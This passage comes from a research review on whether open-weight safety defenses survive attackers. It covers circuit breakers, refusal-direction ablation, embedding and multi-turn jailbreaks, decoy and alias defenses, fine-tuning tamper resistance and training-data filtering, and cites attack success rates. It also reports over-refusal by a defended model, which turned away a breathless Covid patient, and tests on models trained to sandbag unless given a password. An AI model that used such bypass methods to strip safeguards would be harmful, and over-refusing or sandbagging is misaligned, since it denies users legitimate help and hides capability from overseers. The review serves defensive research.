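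At the other extreme, some researchers see no need to hide their vectors. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) alter photographs so that AI models reveal less about the people in them. They fit one steering vector for leaving traits such as age and race out of a description, and another for refusing direct questions about those traits. They then search for small changes to a photograph's pixels that push a model's activations along these vectors. The owner shares only the altered photograph, and no steering code has to run when someone else's model processes it.

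Altering photographs to suppress mentions of personal traits cut those mentions by 59.8% in descriptions by the open model LLaVA-1.5. A second set of alterations raised its refusal rate on direct questions from 2.8% to 72.7%. The first set also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions about images from 62.3% to 47.6%, and the second lowered it to 58.1%.

Xing and colleagues argue that publishing the vectors "discloses nothing about a protected image". The vectors are averages over thousands of pairs of example responses, and anyone with the model can compute them without seeing the protected photograph. The team also found that vectors fitted separately on two related models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, had cosine similarities above 0.7 at every layer, which supports the claim that the vectors reflect the models and not any photograph. The vectors also don't directly reveal the pixel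 changes, because those come from a long search that starts from the photograph.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because an attacker may not need to learn anything about the photograph from the vectors. They could instead use the vectors to search for further pixel changes that cancel the protection. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. The attack they did measure, heavy JPEG compression, needs no vectors. It reduced the suppression of personal traits from 59.8% to 29.4% and the refusal rate from 72.7% to 23.7%, but visibly damaged the picture.

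An operator running CounterSteer can respond when a new attack appears, but a developer who has released weights with circuit breakers built in cannot change the copies that other people have already downloaded.

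## Do circuit breakers hold against attackers who know how they work?

Circuit breakers do not hold against attackers who know how they work. Since 2024, researchers have bypassed them in several ways, and one attack succeeded every time against both defended checkpoints that Gray Swan AI released. But the attackers seem to have gained little from knowing the training method. Most of the attacks needed the model's weights, though one needed only a conversation with the model.

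### How representation rerouting works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting, a technique meant to fix a weakness of refusal training. A model that has learned to refuse can still write harmful text, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal may face no other safeguard. Representation rerouting retrains the model so that the activations that lead to harmful text no longer produce it.

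The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful output, and the retain set contains material the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. In a model that already refuses, a harmful request would produce the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer, so the researchers removed the requests and kept only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's existing refusal behavior.

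During training, a frozen copy of the original model and a trainable copy read the same text. Let $a$ be the original's activation at a chosen layer and $a'$ the trainable copy's. On harmful text, the training reduces the rerouting loss,

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a \cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|}\right),$$

where the fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4). If the trainable copy produces (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the activations are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning all the way round to (−3, −4) gives a cosine of −1, but the loss is still zero, so nothing pushes the activation past a right angle.

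On retained text, the training reduces the distance between the two activations,

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|a - a'\|.$$

The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where α is a constant. At the start all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two losses count equally.

The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their usual direction but does not specify a new one. In one test, Zou and colleagues gave the defended Llama 3 the beginning of a harmful answer. Its activations departed sharply from the original model's while it was still processing that text.

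Zou and colleagues expected circuit breakers to work against attacks they had never seen. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks, and it often fails on new ones. They reasoned that a model needs similar activations to write a harmful answer, whichever attack prompted it. A developer would then have to cover only a defined set of harmful outputs rather than every prompt that might produce them. An attacker also has to keep control throughout a long answer, which gives the defense many chances to interrupt.

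The argument depends on the training reaching all the activations from which the model could write harmful text. The team's own experiments suggest that this coverage is limited. When they trained on a single category of harm, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category.

### The original results

The 2024 tests used requests from HarmBench and ten conditions, of which these are a selection.

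| Attack success rate | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Text found by GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters refusal vectors | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Attacker alters input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
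| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce for anyone.

Critics soon asked whether a simpler defense would work as well, such as a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and stops the answer if it detects harm. In an online discussion, one of the circuit-breaker researchers replied that a probe might perform about the same. The team then compared the two, setting each probe's threshold to reject about as many harmless conversations as the circuit breakers did. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time on average with circuit breakers, 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural-network probe. A critic who had given 70% odds that probes would match circuit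 breakers conceded that this was mostly wrong. The comparison probably favored the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or try to fool them.

The same author told critics that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying, and had never claimed that no jailbreaks remained.

### Attacks on the input embeddings

A model receives each token as a vector called an input embedding. An attacker who controls the model can adjust these vectors directly until the model complies, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to any text. Zou and colleagues considered this attack unrealistically strong. It succeeded 15.7% of the time against the defended Mistral and 9.6% against the defended Llama 3, where it was the most successful attack they tried.

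Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted such low figures, which contradicted earlier work. When they improved the search and sampled more outputs, the attack success rate rose to 100% on both models. The extra samples probably account for part of the rise, but an attacker running a private copy can take as many samples as they like.

Schwinn and Geisler noted that the attack also worked on undefended models, so it did not exploit a flaw that circuit breakers had introduced. They added that the threat matters mainly for open-weight models, because a hosted service normally accepts text and computes the embeddings itself.

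Still, the result removed one of the main reasons to think that circuit breakers had made harmful output inaccessible, because the defended models could produce it when given the right starting vectors.

### Refusing more harmless requests

Circuit breakers also made Llama 3 refuse more harmless prompts. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Confirm Labs, 2024) reported that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that tend to sound suspicious.

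Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller increase, from 2.2% to 6.2%, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One of the Confirm Labs researchers later tried WildChat and got numbers close to the original ones. The two results are compatible because few everyday conversations resemble the prompts in OR-Bench, but those that do can matter. The defended model refused to help a user who had Covid and could barely breathe, apparently because the user had asked for treatment "without breaking the law".

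A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks, so the circuit breakers' results against attacks may partly reflect extra caution. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the probes rejected about as many harmless WildChat conversations as the circuit breakers did but stopped fewer attacks.

### Attacks that use only text

Confirm Labs also searched for text that would get past Llama 3's circuit breakers. The group changed the opening words that the search tried to make the model produce, and found what it called a moderate vulnerability. One commenter objected that the group had chosen the new opening using the same example it tested it on. The group's other attack, which used the model's internal activations to guide the search, broke the model easily, even when the attacking text had to read fluently.

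A broader test followed. GCG normally looks for a prompt $x$ that makes one fixed, agreeable opening $y_0$ as likely as possible:

$$\max_x\ P(y_0 \mid x).$$

A model can write that opening and then carry on harmlessly. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed opening with the model's own responses, which a judge scores for harm:

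$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\text{harm}(y)\big].$$

The search then favors any harmful answer that this particular model might give. On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised the success rate from 2% to 23% against the defended Llama 3 and from 35% to 73% against the undefended model. Circuit breakers therefore still helped, and the attack improved because the objective was better in general, not because it exploited how Zou and colleagues had trained the defense.

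The rate reached 50% when Geisler and colleagues started the search from harmful answers that the original Llama 3 had already given, counting only requests for which they had such answers. This result is some evidence of how strong the defense is, but an attacker who already has the original model's harmful answer doesn't need to extract it again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a 100% success rate on HarmBench without using gradients. Its attack trained a second language model to propose prompts, using the defended model's replies and a score as feedback. The score depended partly on the probabilities the defended model gave to a harmful target text, and many hosted services would not reveal those probabilities. The attacking model also had several attempts at each request, and only the best one counted. This makes the 100% hard to compare with the 3.8% average from 2024, although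 both were measured on the same public benchmark.

An ordinary-looking conversation can also defeat circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful goal gradually over several turns. Across ten goals, 54.2% of the automated conversations succeeded against the defended Llama 3, only slightly fewer than against the original. Zou and colleagues had focused on single-turn conversations, so this does not contradict their results, but it is a serious gap because real chatbot users can send more than one message.

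### Changing the model itself

Despite these failures, circuit breaking remained one of the stronger defenses available for open weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new approach, filtering dangerous topics out of the training data, because Che and colleagues had found circuit breaking the most resistant to tampering in an earlier benchmark.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. On multiple-choice questions, the circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering the training data. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, models with circuit breakers struggled to use it, while filtered models could.

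Further training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles with no special connection to weapons, was enough to quickly undo the circuit breakers. An attacker would therefore not need to collect dangerous material, and someone fine-tuning the model for an innocent purpose could accidentally remove the defense.

Circuit breakers did not help preserve refusal when Truong ablated the refusal direction. Truong used the same refusal score as for AlphaSteer and CAST. After ablation, Llama-3-8B scored 5.54 with circuit breakers and 5.69 without them, and Gemma-2-9B scored −16.02 with them and −16.01 without.

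Truong's result is less damaging than it looks, because rerouting acts on harmful answers and is not meant to strengthen refusals. The refusal score does not measure whether a model that has stopped refusing can write something harmful, which is the more important question. In the original tests, altering refusal vectors produced harmful output from the defended Llama 3 in only 8.7% of cases. Ablating refusal from a model with circuit breakers might therefore turn many refusals into gibberish rather than useful answers. However, the inventors of the defense ran those tests, and Truong's numbers can't be used to check them. Before ablation, the Gemma model's refusal score was also almost the same with and without circuit breakers, so it is hard to tell how much the training had changed the model.

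### A lock that fixed edits could not undo

The best evidence in favor of circuit breaking comes from an experiment by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover this hidden ability without the password by editing activations.

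Their edit moves an activation $x$ to a chosen position along a unit direction $\hat{v}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top}x + t^{*}\hat{v}.$$

The direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the password, and $t^{*}$ is the average position when the password is present. Setting $t^{*}$ to zero gives ordinary ablation.

Where the edit places activations along the direction matters. In one small Qwen model, they were at about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit moved them to about 31, roughly 61% of the way between those values, and then jumped. Ablation moves activations only to zero, which is usually too little. Moving the Qwen model's activations to 68 recovered 98% of the accuracy that the lock had hidden. Across eleven models, the share recovered ranged from 94% to 101%.

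Le and colleagues then added circuit breakers to the lock. The edit that had recovered 99% of the gap now recovered −11%, so the edited model did slightly worse than the locked one. More elaborate fixed edits recovered at most 2%. One of them reproduced the unlocked position along the direction almost exactly but recovered nothing.

The proposed explanation is that circuit breakers reroute activations every time the model runs, so a fixed edit can repair an activation at one layer, but later layers disrupt it again. The password still unlocked nearly all of the ability, which shows that the ability had survived. Removing the adapter, the small set of added weights that contained the circuit breakers, restored the simpler lock.

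In a second test, on a model with circuit breakers that another team had built and released, the attack partly succeeded, but the result was less clear-cut. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when the researchers looked only at which answer the model preferred. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and only 35% counted as a coherent recovery.

Fine-tuning also failed in this study, recovering at most 19%, whereas in *Deep Ignorance* even unrelated training quickly removed circuit breakers. The two studies used different models and suppressed different things, so neither shows how much retraining a given circuit breaker can withstand. Le and colleagues claim only that the fixed edits they tried did not work, and they note that embedding attacks, which adapt to each input, do break circuit breakers.

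### How much did publication contribute?

Separating the weights from the training method makes the causes of these failures easier to see.

| Attack | Access the attacker needed | Knowledge of the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized input embeddings | Weights | Not needed |
| Text found using gradients or activations | Weights | Not needed |
| Further training on ordinary text | Weights | Not needed |
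| Prompts from a trained attacking model | Replies and output probabilities | Supplied, but its effect is unknown |
| Gradual conversation over several turns | Ability to chat | Not needed |

Releasing the weights exposed the defense much more than publishing the method did. With the weights alone, attackers could still have optimized embeddings, searched for adversarial text or retrained the model. If Gray Swan AI had published the method but offered the models only as a hosted service, customers could not have done any of this directly, though they could still have tried to draw out harmful answers gradually over a conversation.

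The original Mistral and Llama 3 checkpoints were already public, so these attacks are mainly useful as evidence about a future model whose developer adds circuit breakers before the first release.

Knowing how circuit breakers work could still help an attacker, but nobody has measured the effect. *The Attacker Moves Second* gave its attacking model the method section of the circuit-breaker paper but did not repeat the attack without it. It did make a similar comparison for MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs an agent a second time with a hidden substitute prompt and checks whether it takes the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation. A large benefit was likely because MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the substitute prompt. Circuit breakers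 don't depend on a similar secret, so knowing the method could help much less.

The published method probably matters most when a company adds circuit breakers to a public model and keeps the defended weights on its own servers. An outsider can't download the defended model but could use the method to train a similar one. Other people can evidently use the method, since Truong, O'Brien and colleagues, and Le and colleagues all applied it to models they chose. The outsider could then develop attacks on the replica, though none of these studies tested whether such attacks would also work on the company's model. The closest parallel is Russinovich's experiment with a refitted CounterSteer vector, in which the attacker failed in all 12 cases, but a steering vector is much easier to reproduce accurately than a retrained model.

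## Can a defense be built to survive publication?

Nobody has yet built a defense that reliably survives publication. The best attempts make attacks slower or more expensive, and most fail against a persistent attacker. Hiding the refusal direction works only until the attacker finds it. Spreading refusal through the model, or training the model to recover from damage, forces the attacker to work harder or accept a worse model. Some developers instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that less of it can be extracted once the model's refusals are gone.

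The defenses that protect refusal all assume that the attacker does not already have the original checkpoint.

### Moving the refusal signal

Truong's refusal aliases keep a model's refusals working but change the signal that carries them. The method edits matrices that write to the residual stream. Suppose one of these matrices outputs $y$, and $\hat{r}$ is the unit direction that carries refusal in its outputs. In the simplest case, the edited matrix outputs

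$$y' = y - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}y + (\hat{r}^{\top}y)\,a,$$

where $a$ is a random vector, the alias. The edit ablates the refusal direction and writes the same amount of the alias in its place.

For example, let the refusal direction be (0, 1, 0), the alias (0.5, 0, 1) and the original output (1, 3, 0). Removing the refusal part leaves (1, 0, 0), and adding three times the alias gives (2.5, 0, 3). This would not trigger refusal in later layers, so Truong also edits the matrices that read the residual stream so that they produce roughly the same result from (2.5, 0, 3) as the unedited matrices would from (1, 3, 0).

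In the ablation test described earlier, where a higher score means more refusal, Llama-3-8B scored 7.85 with aliases and 5.69 without them. Gemma-2-9B scored −1.31 with aliases and −16.01 without, so the attack still removed much of its refusal. The edit also reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell by 1.4 points.

The formula suggests that the aliases move the signal without completely hiding it. Harmful requests still produce more of the alias than harmless ones do, so subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average just after an edited matrix should reveal the alias. The protection probably comes from giving each matrix its own random alias, because Truong's attack removes only one direction from the whole model and that direction cannot match them all. An attacker who estimated a separate direction at every layer might do better. Truong tested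 only one attack and mentions repeated searches and nonlinear probes as possible ways around the defense.

The weights must also encode where the signal went, because later layers use that information. The defense therefore depends on the attacker not knowing how to find it.

### Planting a false signal

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal where it is and add a much larger one beside it. They take over a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each neuron measures how much of the refusal direction its input contains, $a$, and writes

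$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $u$ is the decoy, a direction at right angles to refusal, and $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The factor $\sigma(\beta a)$ is close to 1 when $a$ is large and close to 0 when it is very negative, so the neurons respond mainly to harmful requests.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation was (1, 4) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, a difference of (0, 3). Suppose the decoy points along (1, 0) and both constants are 1. The neurons add about 15.7 units of decoy to the harmful activation and 0.7 to the harmless one, giving (16.7, 4) and (1.7, 1). The difference is now (15, 3). An attacker who computes it gets a direction mostly along the decoy, with a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the refusal direction.

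The team proves an upper limit on this overlap. For a single estimated direction, let $D$ be the length of the decoy part of the difference, $\rho$ the length of everything else, and $\rho_R$ the length of the refusal part. If $D$ is greater than $\rho$, then

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{D - \rho}.$$

In the example the limit is 3 / (15 − 3) = 0.25, slightly above the actual value.

But refusal can be lost even when the overlap is small. If the attacker ablates the estimated direction from (1, 4), before the decoy neurons have acted, the result is about (−0.7, 3.7), and most of the refusal component remains. Ablating it from (16.7, 4), after they have acted, leaves about (−0.1, 0.6). The decoy component is then so large that removing a direction tilted slightly toward refusal also removes most of the refusal component. The average harmless activation ends up at the same point, because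 ablating the direction of the difference between two averages always makes them equal.

The experiments also suggest that adding decoys at right angles to the refusal direction is not enough. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, random decoys lowered the success rate of standard ablation only from 85.1% to 72.3%. The full method lowered it to 1.8%. It trains the decoys by repeatedly simulating the attack and adjusting them so that ablation changes the model's output as little as possible. Without that part of the training, the attack succeeded 43.2% of the time.

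Muhamed and colleagues also tried simply rotating the refusal direction, but this defense failed in 68% of cases once the attacker recomputed the direction on the defended model. Although Truong's aliases are a different edit, they also move the signal by a linear rule, so this result is a reason to test them against stronger attacks.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker who suspects a decoy can estimate a direction, ablate it, and estimate another with the first still ablated. Muhamed and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of this. They also tested an automated tool that searches for effective edits to the weights.

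Decoys were compared with circuit breakers and two other defenses that require retraining. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated, and RepBend retrains a model to rearrange its internal representations.

| Defense on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard ablation | Automated weight editing | Worst result in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |
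| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |

The decoy result in the last column comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons, while the other two columns use a single decoy neuron per layer. The defense needs the extra groups because one strong decoy can mislead someone who removes one direction but not someone who removes many. But dividing a fixed total strength $B$ evenly among $k$ directions leaves each with only $B/\sqrt{k}$. In one experiment, going from one group to four raised the success rate of ablating a single direction from 10% to 27%.

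Collecting more prompts did not help the attacker, whose success rate stayed between 6% and 12% with anywhere from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind. More data reduces random error in an estimate, but the decoy causes a systematic error because every harmful prompt tends to set it off. Looking for the altered neurons and disabling them restored some harmful answers, but attacks still succeeded less often than on the undefended model.

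The attacker in these tests knew that the model contained decoys. Keeping the decoys secret might have delayed the attack, but an attacker whose first ablation failed could still think to try again. The defense relies on the attacker not knowing about the decoys if they make only one estimate, and on how much work they are willing to do if they make repeated estimates.

Preparing the decoys takes about two minutes per run on one GPU, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defenses. This makes decoys practical against people who run a standard tool once. But Young points out that defenses built around estimating a direction may become less useful as attackers adopt methods that do not estimate one.

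### Spreading refusal through a longer answer

Most chat models refuse in a few standard words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that this pattern concentrates refusal in a signal that is easy to find. They train models to give a longer refusal that begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request, then explains why helping would be wrong. For example, a model asked how to forge email addresses for a scam first describes what email spoofing is.

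The training set contained 4,289 harmful prompts with refusals of this kind and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The researchers then looked for the direction whose removal reduced refusals most, rejecting any whose removal left fewer than 70% of answers coherent.

Ablation cut the refusal rate of the ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model from 100% to 20.7%, but the version trained on longer refusals still refused 92.7% of the time. Ablation also cut the refusal rates of two small ordinary Qwen2.5 models to 15.1% and 13.6%, while their retrained versions still refused 90.9% and 96.7% of the time.

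Ablation also damaged the retrained models' other abilities more. The retrained Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and about 11% of its answers were incoherent, while the ordinary version's answers all stayed coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities. If they are right, the defense does not depend on secrecy, because even an attacker who knows about it has to accept a worse model.

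Another possible explanation is that the attack measured activations too early. It measured them while the model read the request, but these models do not refuse until partway through their answers. The estimated direction may reflect the choice to begin with an overview, in which case the attack would leave the later refusal largely intact. An attacker who knew the format could measure activations later. The experiments do not test this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain against such an attacker.

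### Training refusal to recover

A developer can also damage a model's refusals during training while teaching it to refuse anyway, as ReFAT does. According to Young's review, ReFAT reduced the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Another method cut attack success by about 95% by ablating the direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals.

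These defenses do not rely on secrecy, but a model may learn to resist only the kind of damage used in training. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, ReFAT did well against standard ablation, but automated weight editing succeeded against it almost as often as against the undefended model. Young cites a possible reason from a study of a single 7-billion-parameter model. Adversarial safety training moved that model's refusal to an earlier layer but did not spread it over more dimensions, so an attacker who searched the whole model could still find it.

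In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to force the model to learn a second way of refusing. They identify the neurons that are unusually active on harmful prompts, which they call the safety route. They switch these neurons off and collect prompts that the intact model refused but the model without them answered. Then they train the model to prefer its original refusals to those answers, freezing the safety route's weights so the model cannot simply strengthen the neurons it already uses. After training, the old route and the new ones work together.

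The attack in their tests disables the neurons that appear to support refusal. It succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful prompts against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 245 against a version with ordinary safety training, but only 26 against the model trained to recover. The researchers searched for the relevant neurons again in every defended model, so the attack did not fail merely because it targeted neurons identified before the defense was added.

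However, the attacker chose neurons by the same rule that Li and colleagues had used in training, so their result shows that the model can tolerate one round of that kind of damage. An attacker could also disable the second route and search for a third. The protection then depends on how many routes the model has and how long the attacker will keep searching.

### Defenses against fine-tuning can fail without it

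Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterward. SEAM arranges the weights so that fine-tuning the model to give better harmful answers also makes its ordinary answers worse.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs fine-tuning at all. A model usually learns harmful information before it learns to refuse, so removing the refusal may be enough. They tried ablation, as well as writing the first few words of the model's answer for it. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after ablation, on three public sets of harmful prompts:

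| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

The researchers report that success rates against the safeguarded models of different sizes rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, except that TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. Writing the start of the answer had much less effect on the largest models, but adding it to ablation nearly doubled the success rate against a 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, from 41% to 80%.

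The ablation figures are a best case for the attacker, because the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a prompt as a success if any version worked. A single version picked at random succeeded only 4% or 5% of the time against SEAM. But an attacker could first test the versions on separate prompts and keep the best. Ten versions chosen this way achieved, on average, 85% of the attack's full success rate.

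TAR's apparent resistance is harder to interpret. Its HarmBench result is 33% in the main comparison but 77% in the analysis of attack budgets, although both figures are supposed to describe the same search. The TAR model also scored only 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the original model, so some of its failures to give harmful answers may reflect a general loss of ability.

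Kuo and colleagues then propose their own defense, abliteration-resistant tuning. At each training step, it computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where ablation makes harmful text most likely. It applies that ablation temporarily, giving altered weights $\tilde{\theta}$, and then updates the real weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\gamma_1\nabla_{\tilde{\theta}}L_{\text{harm}} + \gamma_2\nabla_{\theta}L_{\text{safe}}\right).$$

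Reducing $L_{\text{harm}}$ makes harmful text less likely in the ablated model, and reducing $L_{\text{safe}}$ preserves safe answers in the normal model. The constants $\eta$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ control the size of each change.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. When it was combined with TAR, ablation succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the combined defense still failed about two-thirds of the time. On a small Gemma model, the method also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

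The researchers conclude that truly robust defenses will have to remove harmful knowledge from the model, because a model that only refuses to share that knowledge still contains it.

### A systematic search for the worst case

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. Most of the attacks use fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal representations as it runs. None is the refusal ablation that Kuo and colleagues tested, so the two studies cover different threats.

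Defenders often test against one fixed attack, which can make a defense look strong if the attack is badly tuned. TamperBench ran 40 trials with different settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result. It excluded trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, by more than 10%, because a damaged model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. Without this limit, one Qwen3 model's accuracy dropped from 59% to 18%.

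Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models could exceed 0.74. Of the five defended models, the one using TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful.

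The team itself also applied seven defenses to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models without preventing most of the harm. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

These defenses can still help against a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues designed an attack with few training steps and only 2% harmful data, then tuned two of the defenses against it. Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of either defense brought harmfulness below 0.82 on any model. For these defenses, how much training and harmful data the attacker uses matters much more than what the attacker knows about the method.

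This also helps explain why published claims can look better than later results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which Hossain and colleagues cite, notes that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside researchers have found that the best defenses withstood several hundred.

### Leaving the knowledge out

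TamperBench did not test models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, whose circuit-breaker experiments appeared in the previous section, trained such models in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering their training text.

The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. A more selective version sent some flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This two-step process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

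The filtered models performed at chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models relearned slowly and withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier defenses had. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which had quickly undone circuit breakers, restored none of the missing knowledge.

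A full description of the filter does little to help an attacker, because they still have to supply what the model never learned. The documents the filter removed would be more useful, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release them.

The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which is not much for a determined group. The researchers acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think obtaining good training material would be the harder part. The biology dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such data relates to the attack's success.

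A filtered model can also still use a passage that contains the answer, as the comparison with circuit breakers showed. Even models with both defenses did not withstand an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage. Someone who supplies the passage already has the information, so the model may help them less than it would by recalling facts they could not find.

Filtering training data probably works better against some kinds of harm than others. Earlier work found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them less robust. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of their training documents, but need no special knowledge to insult people or agree to harmful requests. A filter cannot easily remove the tendency to do either, so developers would still need models to refuse many requests.

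*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the approach from text models to models trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because those are the most likely to be useful for dangerous work.

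Developers can also train a model to be worse at predicting unwanted material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous material. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much text as a model trained with filtering alone.

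### Does slow relearning mean that knowledge is missing?

*Deep Ignorance* measures protection by the amount of training an attacker needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges this measure. Two models can give the same answer to every question and still learn at different speeds, because the same behavior can come from different arrangements of weights.

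A model might multiply its input by a single number, $w = 2$. Its developer could instead store $v = 200$ and have the model compute $w = 0.01v$. The model would behave exactly as before, but a gradient descent step at the same learning rate would change $w$ by only one ten-thousandth as much, because the factor of 0.01 shrinks both the gradient and its effect on $w$. The model would seem much harder to retrain even though nothing it learned had been removed, and an attacker who noticed the scaling could undo it and train at full speed.

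The paper applies this idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. It reports that rearranging the weights of the unfiltered model is an easy way to reproduce the apparent resistance of the filtered one, and concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account.

This casts doubt on the claim that the filtered models are unusually slow to learn the missing facts. It doesn't show that they already contain those facts. They did poorly on the biology tests before any attack, and an attacker would still have to train them. A fair test would let the attacker rearrange the weights of both models first and then compare how much training each one needs. The same doubt applies to *DETER*, whose main result also compares how much fine-tuning text two models require.

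## Can published steering files be tampered with?

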